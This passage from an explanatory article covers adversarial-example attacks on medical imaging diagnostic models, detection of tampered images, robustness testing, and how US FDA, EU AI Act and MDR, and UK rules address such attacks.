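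For that reason, a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that nobody has tried. An investigator would normally need to compare an image with the original to confirm an attack. Finlayson and colleagues propose that imaging devices store a hash of each image, a short code used in digital signatures, as soon as they create it. They also suggest that an independent third party could process the raw images, so that neither the doctor nor the insurer can alter them. If no hash exists, running a detector on stored images might still find careless attacks.

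### Testing without an attacker

Some researchers value these tests even if no one ever attacks a hospital, because a successful perturbation can reveal what a model relies on. In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA gives the example of a model that may learn to recognise rulers because photographs of melanomas tend to include them. If a Carlini-Wagner attack on such a model changes mostly the ruler's pixels and barely alters the lesion, the developer has good reason to suspect that the model relies on the ruler, and can check by removing it from the image. Most perturbations are harder to interpret because they spread faint patterns over large areas.

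The FDA's cybersecurity guidance gives another reason to examine rare failures. A software fault that occurs only occasionally may be acceptable in normal use, but an attacker who finds it could trigger it continuously. The same applies to a diagnostic model's rare errors.

Others prefer to test models against changes that occur naturally, such as a new scanner, a different patient population or a blurred image, because these changes will certainly happen, while an attack may not. The disagreement is partly about whether resistance to attacks predicts resistance to natural changes. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori and colleagues, 2020) evaluated 204 models that classify everyday photographs and found that robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. The medical results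 from Mouton and colleagues were more encouraging, but their blur and noise were also artificial.

A hospital that wants to know how often a model will fail next year should therefore start by testing the model against natural changes. A Carlini-Wagner test cannot estimate that rate, but it is more relevant where someone has a motive to cheat.

### United States

For many diagnostic products, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act imposes binding security duties. It applies to a "cyber device", which contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. The FDA interprets the second condition broadly and includes devices that can connect unintentionally. When a company applies to market such a device, it must provide

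- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale,
- evidence of processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and
- a list of the software components.

A separate regulation requires manufacturers to verify and validate the device's design. Neither duty specifies an adversarial-example test.

The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, issued on 3 February 2026, explains how companies can meet these duties. It is not binding, and the FDA states that "should" means a recommendation. The tests recommended in its testing section include penetration tests, code analysis and fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed or unexpected inputs. A fuzz test is unlikely to find a Carlini-Wagner example, because the altered image is a valid file with ordinary pixel values that the software processes without fault. The section also lists "robustness" under malformed and unexpected inputs, but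 it doesn't specify an adversarial-example attack, budget or pass mark.

A manufacturer can still include these attacks in the security testing that the FDA recommends. The FDA asks for evidence that security controls work against the threats in the manufacturer's threat model, so a manufacturer that lists altered images as a threat should test its controls against them. The test report should state the methods, scope and duration, and how independent the testers were from the developers. The FDA also recommends repeating security tests at regular intervals after release, for example annually.

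The FDA recommends that companies track how many vulnerabilities they have patched and how long each patch took, but these measures fit adversarial examples poorly. A developer can correct a coding error, but a retrained model will still have adversarial examples, though these may require larger changes to the image. For this kind of weakness, the change in the size of the smallest successful perturbation would be more informative than a count of patches.

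The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, marked "Not for Implementation", recommends that companies assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", in proportion to the risk. This wording fits natural changes more easily than deliberate attacks. The draft's cybersecurity section lists "model evasion", in which someone crafts inputs to deceive a model, as an example of a threat, but does not prescribe a method for testing it.

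The FDA had placed the final version of the draft guidance on its lower-priority B-list for fiscal 2026. Finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The guidance was therefore still a draft at the start of October 2026, and even the final version will only be a recommendation.

These rules may not cover the fraud cases that Finlayson and colleagues consider. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that healthcare also uses AI for financial and administrative work, and that the FDA regulates only some healthcare applications as medical devices. Whether an insurer's image-checking model counts as a medical device depends on its intended use. If it does not, the insurer could deploy it without FDA review, even though attackers have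 the clearest financial motive in this setting.

### European Union

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal requirement to address adversarial examples. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the security measures must address adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A diagnostic image model is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products before sale. Most diagnostic software falls into this group.

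Article 15 will be binding for medical devices from 2 August 2028. The original date was 2 August 2027, but the Omnibus amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year.

The words "where appropriate" allow a manufacturer to argue that a particular product needs little protection, for example because a radiologist always reads the image first. The article also refers to attacks by "unauthorised third parties". It is unclear whether this covers a doctor who is authorised to submit images but alters them for profit, although the sentence on adversarial examples does not repeat the limit. The article does not specify how large a perturbation a model must withstand. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and technical standards may eventually specify the size.

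The Medical Device Regulation is already binding. It requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including information security, and to set minimum IT security requirements for its use, but it does not mention adversarial examples. In June 2025, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and its AI Board published joint guidance, MDCG 2025-6, on how the regulation and the AI Act fit together. Under the guidance, a manufacturer can cover both laws in one set of technical documents, and the notified body can check both in one assessment. The guidance is not binding, and its timetable is out of date because it predates the Omnibus.

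### United Kingdom

Great Britain has no equivalent of Article 15 for medical devices. Diagnostic software there falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are binding but predate deep learning and do not mention adversarial examples. Under the government's voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, developers should test the security of their models before release, but the code sets no perturbation budget.

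The UK's device rules are due to change. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, reports that the government plans a reformed framework with a new domestic route to certification, and an "International Reliance Framework" that it intended to put before Parliament by autumn 2026. Under the reliance framework, the UK would accept some of trusted foreign regulators' work on a device. How much adversarial testing such a device has undergone may depend largely on what the foreign regulator asked for.
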